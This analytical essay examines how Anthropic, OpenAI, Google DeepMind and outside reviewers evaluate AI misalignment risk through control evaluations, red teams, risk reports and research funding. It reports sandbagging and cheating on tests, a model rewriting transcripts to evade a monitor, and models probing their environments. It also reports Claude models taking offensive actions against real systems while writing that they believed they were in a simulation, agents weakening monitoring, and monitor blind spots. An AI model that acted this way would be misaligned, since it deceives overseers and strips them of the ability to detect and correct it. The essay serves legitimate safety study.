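METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so the review did not independently test how hard the models had tried.

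### Further training

If a model is hiding an ability, testers can try to train it to use that ability. The best evidence that this works comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers but could not do so reliably. Judging the models by their outputs failed, and methods that used their internals looked more promising but were also unreliable.

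Further training was much better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But training was a poor way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

For a control evaluation, the company needs an attack as strong as the agent could make. Training that recovers hidden ability helps produce one even if nobody learns why the first attacks were weak, so the company doesn't need to know whether the red team was sandbagging.

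The result may not carry over easily to attacks on safeguards, though. Testers can usually find a solution to a hard mathematics problem to show the model. They can only demonstrate a successful attack if they have already found one, and they worry most about attacks that only the model knows. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example because it rewards success, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. The models in the game had also learned to sandbag through fine-tuning, and a model that learned to sandbag during its main training might give it up less easily.

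Training can also make a model's results unrealistically good. Anthropic warns that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would do this by teaching the model a skill it did not have before. The company suggests giving a model a hidden goal through training and then measuring how well it keeps the secret during ordinary work. This would remove the artificial instructions that reveal the test and the need to put the secret in the prompt.

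In a control evaluation, overestimating the agent's skill at attacking is safer than underestimating it, because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. But if a company designs its safeguards for an attacker far more skilled than its agent, it may restrict the agent so much that it is hardly worth using.

### Human red teams

People have no motive to protect the agent, so a human red team removes the conflict of interest. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models, and METR's exercise also included attacks written by a model. In its April update, Anthropic reports how the human and model attacks fared against an early version of one of its monitors and a later version that reasons before it decides.

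| Source of the attacks | Detection by the early monitor | Detection by the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human, medium effort | 5 of 10 strategies | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| Human, best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

If Anthropic had seen only the last row, the monitor would have looked very strong. The human attacks showed that there was a strategy the monitor almost never caught. The model did badly even though the testers told it something about that strategy, in more detail for some attacks than others. The figures can't show whether the model was incapable or holding back, but Anthropic didn't need to know this to judge the monitor, because the human attacks had already revealed the monitor's weakness.

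Anthropic nevertheless relies on the model's apparent ignorance in another part of its case. It knew of gaps in its monitoring, including some it considered worse than anything METR's tester found. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these gaps, and Anthropic thought the models were unlikely to exploit them competently without being told the details. But a model that had worked out the gaps and wanted to use them later would have had good reason not to name them. The test also included a model version with fewer refusals, but this again deals with reluctance better than with hiding.

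Human red teams are slow, and in three weeks one person can try only a small sample of what a capable agent might try over a year. As agents overtake human experts, a red team's failure also becomes weaker evidence that an agent would fail.

A control evaluation can also underestimate a model because the testers put in too little effort. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that the monitor it uses during training would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt, the model never brought a case below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor, because it doesn't train its models against that monitor. Even so, testers who stopped after one attempt would have recorded the same zero success rate that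 a sandbagging model would produce.

### Earlier models and internal signals

Developers can also compare a new model's score with those of its predecessors. A large drop with no obvious cause is a reason to investigate. Anthropic found that performance on its side-task tests rose by a plausible amount from one generation to the next, and it doubted that Mythos Preview could fake a score that fitted the trend so well, especially without mentioning that it was doing so.

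Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other tests, which measured whether it could keep a password secret through a long conversation and whether it could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Anthropic called this surprising but found ordinary explanations. In the password test, Mythos Preview matched or slightly beat the other models in most situations but was weaker against one kind of attack, as was the older Opus 4.5. For the low-rate test, researchers read many transcripts and found that the model second-guessed itself, which explained its lower score.

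These explanations are reasonable, and the comparison showed Anthropic where to look. But a trend can't reveal that a model improved by less than it could have. The comparison is also weakest after a large jump in ability. Mythos Preview was such a jump, so Anthropic gave less weight to experience with prior models.

Internal signals could help more here than in ordinary monitoring, because testers only need to check the red team's attempts. The probe in the earlier example caught 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, but in deployment nearly all its alarms were false because deception was rare. Suppose the red team holds back in 15 of its 300 attempts, and a probe for holding back has the same error rates. It would raise about 14 true alarms and 3 false ones, and people could read all 17 transcripts.

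Nobody has shown that a probe for natural sandbagging has error rates like these, and the institute's auditing game gives some reason to doubt it. A probe might also fail to distinguish hiding an ability from honest reluctance or caution. Still, even an alarm with an unclear cause would be reason to suspect that the model may not have been trying, which is enough to stop testers from relying on the 1%.

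### When models cheat

Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five models it tested had cheated on capability tests. A model that finds the answers or exploits a faulty grader can get credit for a task it could not have done honestly.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Without cheating, it could have passed anywhere from 40 to 60, because it might have solved some or all of those 20 honestly. So testers may overrate the model if they count every pass, and underrate it if they count each cheat as a failure.

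The effect of cheating on a control evaluation depends on when it happens. If a model acting as the red team tricks the scorer into recording a leak that never occurred, the safeguards look too weak. Evaluators can catch this by checking whether the dummy data got out. Cheating is more dangerous when the company is choosing its red team. The company might give its coding agent and the model above the same 100 tasks, and find that the agent passes 55 without cheating. It would conclude that the model matched the agent, although the model's honest score could be as low as 40. When the model's attacks failed, the safeguards would look stronger than they are.

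Sometimes the cheating is itself evidence about control. Kumari describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which models tried to find the solutions by probing the environment around the test. In a later analysis of a related training run, OpenAI found models searching for hidden files and inspecting network settings. Discarding such runs gives a cleaner capability score, but it also removes evidence that the model can look for ways round restrictions, which is close to what a control evaluation is meant to measure.

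### Is ability easier to draw out than motive?

A model that recognises a control evaluation can sandbag, or deliberately hold back, to produce a reassuring result. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for behavioural tests, and in both cases repeating the test may not help. Whether the two problems are equally serious depends on what testers can do about each.

For now, a model's abilities seem easier to draw out than its motives. Testers can push a model towards success with better prompts, more attempts, feedback or training, and any success is evidence against the safeguards. If they push too hard, they will usually overestimate the danger. Testers learn much less by trying to influence a model's motives. Training a model to behave well can change its aims or only teach it to hide them. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models confessed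 to things they had not been trained to do.

Evaluators can also have a human, an older model or another company's model attack the same safeguards, and any weakness they find is real. A test of what the agent wants, however, has to be run on the agent itself.

This advantage is smaller for sabotage than for mathematics, because testers may have no successful attack to demonstrate and training against the monitor can teach new skills. It will also shrink as agents improve. Once an agent can find attacks that no person or other model can, the company will have to rely on the agent's own effort, and whether it can trust that effort depends on the agent's motives. Anthropic falls back on what it believes about its models' goals, which suggests that this is already happening in some tests.

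The company with the coding agent could first have people attack the safeguards, then train an isolated copy of the agent on the attacks that worked, repair the safeguards, and have the copy attack them. If 300 of the copy's attempts failed, 1% would be a fair upper bound for attacks close to those that people had found. For attacks that only the agent could devise, the company would still have to decide how much to trust that the copy had tried its hardest. It could at least publish the 5% figure next to the 1%.

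## How do companies combine the three kinds of evidence?

A company that can't be sure its red team tried hard enough will want other evidence too. Leading developers combine tests of behaviour, some study of models' internals, and safeguards. The combination adds less if a single mistake could undermine several parts at once. This is easiest to examine in Anthropic's risk reports, where the company argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

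Anthropic began with a practice run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

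### The February argument

The February 2026 report was Anthropic's first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The part on misalignment concerns sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could increase that likelihood very substantially, for example by half or more.

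For Claude Opus 4.6, the argument had four claims about the model and a fifth part about safeguards.

| Part of the argument | Main kind of evidence | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models and training gives little reason to expect dangerous goals | Past behaviour and knowledge of the training | The other evidence has to overcome a higher starting risk |
| The alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly behaviour | Anthropic has a model that may attempt sabotage |
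| The model could not have undermined that assessment | Behaviour in capability tests, with some exploratory interpretability | The clean assessment loses most of its value |
| The model has limited hidden reasoning and limited ability on long tasks | Behaviour in capability tests | Serious sabotage becomes practical |
| Monitoring and security reduce the risk | Safeguards | Only the model's own limits stand in the way of an attempt |

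The third row also supports the other evidence. A clean assessment means little if the model could have deceived the assessors. Anthropic also relies on experience with earlier models, inferring that they had no dangerous goals partly from the absence of warning signs, but that absence is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden such signs.

The claim about limited ability weakens as models improve. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as capable, though not fully reliable, on many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It added that serious sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did technical work with as little oversight as senior employees get, depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Two months later, it described Claude Mythos Preview as capable on tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and said it could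 not rule out any of the harms it was considering based only on limits to the model's access.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 makes largely the same case as the February report. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the alignment assessment.

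If METR is right about this, Opus 4.6 may have behaved well in the assessment because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's remaining reasons for confidence would then be its experience with earlier models, Opus 4.6's limited abilities and the safeguards. The experience with earlier models would also be weaker evidence, because it comes partly from similar assessments.

METR agreed with the rating partly because, by the time of its review, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This record was not part of Anthropic's argument, and METR would have been less confident without it. Real use is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on how realistic a test is. But it arrives only after release, and Anthropic uses its models internally before then, where several kinds of sabotage would take place. A few weeks without incidents also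 can't rule out a model that is waiting to act. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. It considered this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, again because it thought they were poor at hiding things.

METR also reviewed a version dated 3 March, using material that Anthropic had not made public and METR's own measurements of the model's ability to complete long software tasks. Those measurements make METR's judgement somewhat independent of Anthropic, although METR still depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence about how the model behaved inside the company.

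### Two pillars in April

The April update on Mythos Preview reorganised the argument around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic calls its answers to these questions the two pillars of its risk estimate. The alignment pillar is based on audits, experience with earlier models, early use inside the company and checks on training. The monitoring and security pillar is based on evidence about how well the safeguards work and how much of the model's activity they cover.

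This structure explains why Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than earlier models, even though it described the model as apparently its best-aligned release so far. The new model was more capable, and people used it with less supervision. If, for example, better alignment halved the chance of an attempt while greater skill tripled the chance of success, the risk would rise by half.

Audits and monitoring protect a company best when they rely on independent evidence, but Anthropic supports both with the same tests of covert capabilities, meaning the model's ability to undermine oversight. If those tests underestimate the model, Anthropic will be too confident both that the audits would have revealed a harmful goal and that the monitors would catch the model acting on it.

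The April update also gives more weight to evidence about the training itself, which does not fit neatly under behaviour, internals or safeguards. Before training, Anthropic checked the model's training environments for flaws that might reward cheating and, separately, for any that might reward seeking power. It found and fixed numerous flaws of the first kind, and found nothing concerning in the second check. But some flawed environments got through, and Anthropic had not measured how well the checks work. More broadly, it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable for Mythos Preview but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

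### Eight claims around covert capabilities

The August report describes the situation on 15 July, when Anthropic's leading models were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

The report starts from a new definition of misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so a model that schemes without writing anything down counts as misaligned even when its answer looks innocent.

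Under this definition, behaviour alone can't establish that a model is free of misalignment. Anthropic instead estimates the expected catastrophic harm and divides it up. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, so that it appears across many situations, or it may depend on a narrow context that tests could miss. With $k$ standing for each of these possibilities, the calculation is

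$$R = \sum_k P_k H_k U_k + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H_k$ is the catastrophic harm expected from it without mitigation, and $U_k$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sum covers eight pathways, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping from the company's control. $R_{\text{other}}$ covers harm by any other route, and $R_{\text{engineered}}$ covers misalignment that somebody creates deliberately.

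Anthropic supports its estimate with eight claims.

| Claim | What it mainly rests on | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Behaviour in capability tests, with some internal evidence | Many of the other claims fail too |
| 2. Known misalignment is unlikely to do much catastrophic harm | Behaviour already observed | Safeguards have to contain the harm |
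| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Behaviour, past experience and knowledge of training | Only safeguards remain, and Anthropic trusts them least in this case |
| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is unlikely to do much harm | The same evidence, with less confidence, and limits on ability | Safeguards have to contain the harm |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards | The case depends on the expected harm being low to begin with |
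| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards | The case depends on such misalignment being very unlikely |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the risk well enough | Expert judgement | The estimate omits a source of harm, however sound the rest is |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Safeguards and judgements about people's motives | The total rises even if the model's ordinary training went well |

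None of the eight claims rests mainly on internal evidence, although thezvi finds some reassurance in what natural language autoencoders show about evaluation awareness. Interpretability could matter most for the claim about covert capabilities if it could detect a skill that a model was hiding, but current tools are some way from doing that reliably.

### Evidence that fails together

Anthropic makes four fairly cautious arguments against pervasive misalignment. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of the actual training process. Anthropic concludes that the four together make it "very unlikely".

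This is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but like stacked safeguards, they add less if they can fail together. Much of the evidence depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment in earlier models, in its experiments or in the assessment. This assumption fails if models are good at hiding it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the claim about covert capabilities. Suppose that, if models lack such capabilities, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and safeguards would fail to prevent half of the harm. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. If models have strong covert capabilities, a clean record counts for much less, so the chance of misalignment might be 10%, and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm. That gives 9%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that models have these capabilities, the overall figure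 is

$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 1.35\%.$$

Two thirds of that risk comes from the 10% of cases where the first claim is wrong. More evidence for the other claims would do little to reduce that part of the risk unless the evidence would still be valid for a model that was good at hiding.

thezvi regards Anthropic's formula as an accounting identity: true by definition, but of doubtful use because nobody knows how to measure its parts. That seems too harsh. The decomposition lets a critic see which estimate carries the weight. But the claims say "low" and "somewhat likely" where the formula needs numbers, and readers can't multiply words.

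He has a better objection to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. It would then appear well behaved in every test it recognised and misbehave throughout real work. In Anthropic's terms this misalignment is context-dependent, so it falls under the fourth claim, in which the company has less confidence. The "very unlikely" in the third claim therefore does not apply to the kind of model that evaluation awareness makes most worrying.

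### From repeated attempts to a response

Anthropic argues that if one of its models had a harmful aim and acted on it inside the company, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, provided the company could still reverse the harm. Its reasoning is that the model would probably have to make many attempts, and many of those would occur in parts of its work that Anthropic records and checks. Monitoring would probably detect at least one attempt, and Anthropic would then probably respond in time.

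The earlier formula for catching at least one of $n$ independent attempts can be extended to cover the other steps. If a fraction $m$ of the attempts fall on monitored surfaces, monitoring catches a fraction $c$ of those, and the company responds adequately with probability $r$, the chance that it stops the agent is

$$r\left[1-(1-mc)^n\right].$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitoring covers 80% of the work done by the coding agent from the earlier examples and catches 10% of the sabotage attempts in that work, and that the company responds adequately 90% of the time. If the agent makes 30 attempts, the company has about an 83% chance of stopping it. If the agent needs only five attempts, the chance falls to about 31%. If it can confine its sabotage to the 20% of its work that isn't monitored, the chance is zero however many attempts it makes.

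The number of harmful acts a model attempts depends more on its aim than on the company's monitoring. Anthropic expects that a catastrophe would take many such acts, which is plausible for slow damage to a research programme but less plausible for a single flaw in an important piece of code. thezvi adds that Anthropic already sees its models misbehave in minor ways and tolerates some of it, so the company might detect an early attempt at something worse and mistake it for more minor misbehaviour.

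Anthropic considers two main ways a model could cause irreversible harm: escaping to run on outside computers, or continuing to run inside the company without authorisation. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in these cases too, but thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping or limit the damage afterwards. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines a model's actions after they happen. Its defences against irreversible acts therefore have to include measures that block an action in advance, such as isolated environments, protection for the model's weights and review of code changes.

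Anthropic is less worried about customers' use of its models than about its own use, which involves more work and gives the models more freedom. But it claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from customers' use.

### A poor showing for detection

Four incidents let Anthropic see how well it finds problems in its own records. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

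Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. That scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

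The wide search is reassuring evidence that such incidents are uncommon, at least if Claude reliably reviews transcripts from other Claude models. But it is not reassuring that at least six months passed before anyone discovered the January incident. thezvi objects that Anthropic looked back through its records only after events at OpenAI prompted it to, and asks whether the company would notice if its models were misbehaving.

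These tests were external, while Anthropic's four-step argument covers internal work, so they do not directly measure how well the company monitors that work. But they show that a transcript can be stored without being monitored. If the company could reverse a harm within a week, finding it after half a year would probably be too late.

The incidents also suggest that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what it believes. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. A reviewer who took the written belief at face value would have thought the model was confused. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited the transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.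 Of the misaligned behaviour in the four incidents, Anthropic says this concerns it most.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by the end of August to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither alignment problem requires a secret long-term aim. The list of eight pathways is mostly about deliberate sabotage, and thezvi thinks it draws attention away from this sort of incidental damage. He also argues that having answers for the eight listed dangers is little evidence that Anthropic could handle an unlisted one, because it designed those answers with the eight in mind. A fairer test would use dangers nobody had prepared for, much as researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training.

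### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating stayed almost the same for most of a year, while its models became far more capable.

| Date | Main models considered | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
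| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi reads Anthropic's claims as still implying a "very low" risk from the pathways that the report covers, and thinks the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. He agrees with the higher rating and would have given it even if he had accepted every claim.

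Raising the rating was a sensible response to evidence that the argument might have an unidentified flaw. It also shows that the argument only loosely determines the rating. If general uncertainty can raise the rating one step, readers need to know how much uncertainty would raise it another. The names of the ratings are also easy to confuse. The summary of the June report on Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to "very low" to match the main text.

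Outside checking of the August argument was limited. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested its own external review but had not done so.

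Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review. Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment in particular. That criticism is useful whatever its source, but Claude's agreement with the rest of the report is weaker evidence, because a model hiding misalignment would also have reason to agree.

The August argument includes a claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. By November, the evidence on awareness was harder to dismiss. Anthropic classed 43% of audit transcripts as test-aware for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema explains, that classification is meant to show that awareness shaped a concrete choice, not merely that the model noticed a test. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed but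 complained that the company's risk ratings in general come down to "vibes".

### OpenAI's three sources of evidence

OpenAI described a different combination in December 2026. Fixed tests let the company compare one model with the next, observation of models in training and in use shows how they behave in situations that nobody staged, and agents audit other models for failures that the other two methods would not reveal.

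Each source can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. A fixed test can give a wrong estimate of how often a model misbehaves in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen found, and records of that use can correct it. Some dangerous situations rarely arise in real use, but an auditing agent can construct them. Records of use can sometimes show how often these situations arise, which the agent's audits can't.

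All three, however, depend mainly on what models do and write. A model that behaved well whenever it might be observed could pass the fixed tests, show no misbehaviour in use and leave the auditors with no problems to report. OpenAI's approach is therefore most convincing for the overeager, careless misbehaviour that the company sees in its coding agents. To guard against a patient model with a hidden aim, OpenAI would need either better evidence from the model's internals or safeguards that work even if nobody knows the aim.

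Observation in use also serves as a safeguard, so when it is faulty, OpenAI loses both evidence about its models and some of its ability to stop them. In October 2026, outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened monitoring during routine work. Anthropic's four-step argument would be vulnerable to similar faults, because it depends on monitored surfaces staying monitored.

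### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety proposes two lines of defence against misalignment, with interpretability supporting both. The first is to align the model through better training and better supervision of its work. The second is to use monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, much as an organisation protects itself against an employee it doesn't trust.

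This closely resembles Anthropic's two pillars from April, but the emphasis differs. Anthropic's reports assess how risky particular models are now and use the alignment evidence to argue that an attempt is unlikely. Google DeepMind's paper is a research plan that calls for the second line of defence to hold even if the first has failed completely, and a control evaluation tests whether it does.

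Keeping the two lines separate avoids some of their shared reliance on covert capabilities. If the safeguards withstand a strong human red team, the result holds whether or not the model hid its aims in an audit, provided the red team matches the model's skill. Once red teams can no longer do that, companies will have to rely more on the first line, which will require much better evidence about models' aims than any of the three has published so far.

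## How do laboratories and governments divide their effort?

Companies will get better evidence about their models' aims only if somebody pays for the research. Outsiders can see promises, job pages and a few grant totals, but they can't use these to calculate how much is spent on this research compared with control. Anthropic publishes dated safety goals without staff numbers or budgets, and the UK government announced £27 million for alignment research without breaking the total down by research area.

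### Dated goals at Anthropic

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets public goals with target dates, partly to push departments that have to work together. The goal closest to control is to have, by 1 January 2027, complete, central records of its critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. By July 2027 it aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements that would make its models harder to steal or tamper with.

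Until October the roadmap also covered interpretability. Anthropic had aimed, by 1 October 2026, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments to add meaningful information beyond behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the old wording, records high confidence in the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. On 19 October the company retired the whole goal in its current form while it thinks about which goals work best for alignment.

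Outsiders can now hold Anthropic to a date for monitoring but no longer to one for interpretability. This is only weak evidence that the company is choosing monitoring over interpretability. Anthropic reports that interpretability now features in all its recent system cards, and the shortfall it admits to is in how extensively it tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models. A missing date also doesn't mean that nobody is doing the work. In May, Anthropic decided against a new dated goal for data retention even though it was starting a major project on the subject, because it expected other internal processes to keep the project moving. The same may be true of interpretability.

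Hiring adds little evidence about how laboratories divide their effort. On an undated job page, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic wrote that it had no open manager posts but was actively growing its team of research engineers and scientists. This suggests that the team was growing, but its starting size is unknown.

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the British fund pays for other people's research, so it doesn't show how the company divides its own. OpenAI also uses a significant amount of computing power to monitor Astra. This is a real investment in control, but comparing it with the company's interpretability work would require a matching figure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has explained how its priorities changed, but the explanation doesn't include how many people work on them.

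### Britain's alignment fund

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. That was a large sum for the field, since Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The total had reached £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, by the time AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI chose the projects from more than 800 applications.

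AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals, which do not correspond to a split between control and interpretability. The first, to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, is close to a definition of control. The second is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Interpretability could serve either goal, since a probe might catch an attempt and a better understanding of training might prevent one.

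The three projects AISI picked out as examples are also hard to sort. The nonprofit LawZero is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, in language people can read. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the economics of incentives and information to both alignment and control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. None is clearly interpretability work, and only the second is partly about control.

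A full breakdown would also be an unreliable guide to what the British government considers most valuable. AISI explains in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. If it gave interpretability little money, it may have thought others were already funding that work.

When AISI announced the grants, it expected to open another round in the summer, but it describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely on the home page of *The Alignment Project*. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

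### Who counts as a control researcher?

Even a company that published its accounts would have to decide what to count. Suppose the company with the coding agent has 20 people working on safety.

| What they do | People | Control? | Interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design safeguards and attack them as a red team | 5 | Yes | No |
| Search the agent's internals for hidden aims | 5 | No | Yes |
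| Build probes that monitor the agent at work | 4 | Arguably | Arguably |
| Limit which systems the agent can reach, as security engineers | 6 | Arguably | No |

The company could honestly report that it favours either control or interpretability, depending on how it classifies its probe builders and security engineers. It has five people on control and nine on interpretability if it counts the probe builders as interpretability researchers and leaves out the security engineers, but fifteen on control and five on interpretability if it counts both groups as control.

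Real companies' effort is also hard to count by category. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed monitoring, security controls and alignment audits together as its mitigations against sabotage. An appendix on monitoring and related safeguards lists the informal monitoring staff do as they use the models, as well as safety research on the models. If these count as control, most of Anthropic's employees do a little control work. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the mechanistic interpretability team says its scope includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability, so a count of its members would overstate the effort that goes into reading models' internals.

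Computing power is no better as a measure of effort. Probes use very little of it, while a language model that reads every action an agent takes uses a lot. A company could split its researchers evenly between interpretability and control and still use far more computing power on control.

Security raises a further problem, because a company would protect its models from thieves even if it fully trusted the models' aims. A more informative question would be what the company would stop doing if it no longer worried about misalignment. Companies could estimate this, but outsiders could hardly do so.

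### Three pressures towards surface tests

Seth and Sankarapu argue that incentives push developers and governments towards behavioural tests. Developers want to release models quickly, governments want their national industries to keep up with foreign rivals, and behavioural tests are easier to carry out and score than an investigation of a model's internals.

Seth and Sankarapu also suggest that once regulators accept a behavioural test as proof of safety, the people who write the next law are likely to copy the standard. They present this feedback loop as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but do not claim to have proved that it operates.

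Anthropic, the company most associated with interpretability, listed time pressure among the risks to its earlier interpretability goal, because using these techniques on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

Another of Anthropic's goals was easier to measure because it had a clear pass mark. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find weaknesses in its filters against weapons-related requests at least as well as the outside participants in its reward scheme. The threat there is misuse by people, not a misaligned model. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and Anthropic completed the goal almost three months early. It's much harder to say when interpretability has added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Two goals at one company can only illustrate the argument.

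National competition is harder to detect in any single decision. Seth and Sankarapu point out that in 2025 the UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute, and that a series of international summits shifted their theme from safety to impact. They acknowledge that each change had its own cause. Names are also a weak measure of effort, since the UK institute funded its 60 alignment projects after it was renamed.

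These pressures only partly favour control over interpretability. A control evaluation produces a number without anyone having to understand the model, and this ease of measurement should encourage its use. But monitors use computing power, and safeguards that wait for approval slow an agent down. A company in a hurry might prefer a clean behavioural test to either control or interpretability. If the argument is right, we should expect too little effort on both, but we can't clearly predict how it will be split.

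### Has ambitious interpretability retreated?

Seth and Sankarapu also claim that the largest developers other than Anthropic have moved away from ambitious interpretability. This is true of Google DeepMind, whose team says it has shifted its strategy away from ambitious reverse-engineering and calls on other researchers to do the same.

The team's reasons only partly fit the incentive argument. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Researchers who drop a method because a simpler one works better are responding to evidence. They may also be responding to the pressure Seth and Sankarapu describe, to choose problems on which progress is easy to measure, and an outsider can't easily separate the two motives.

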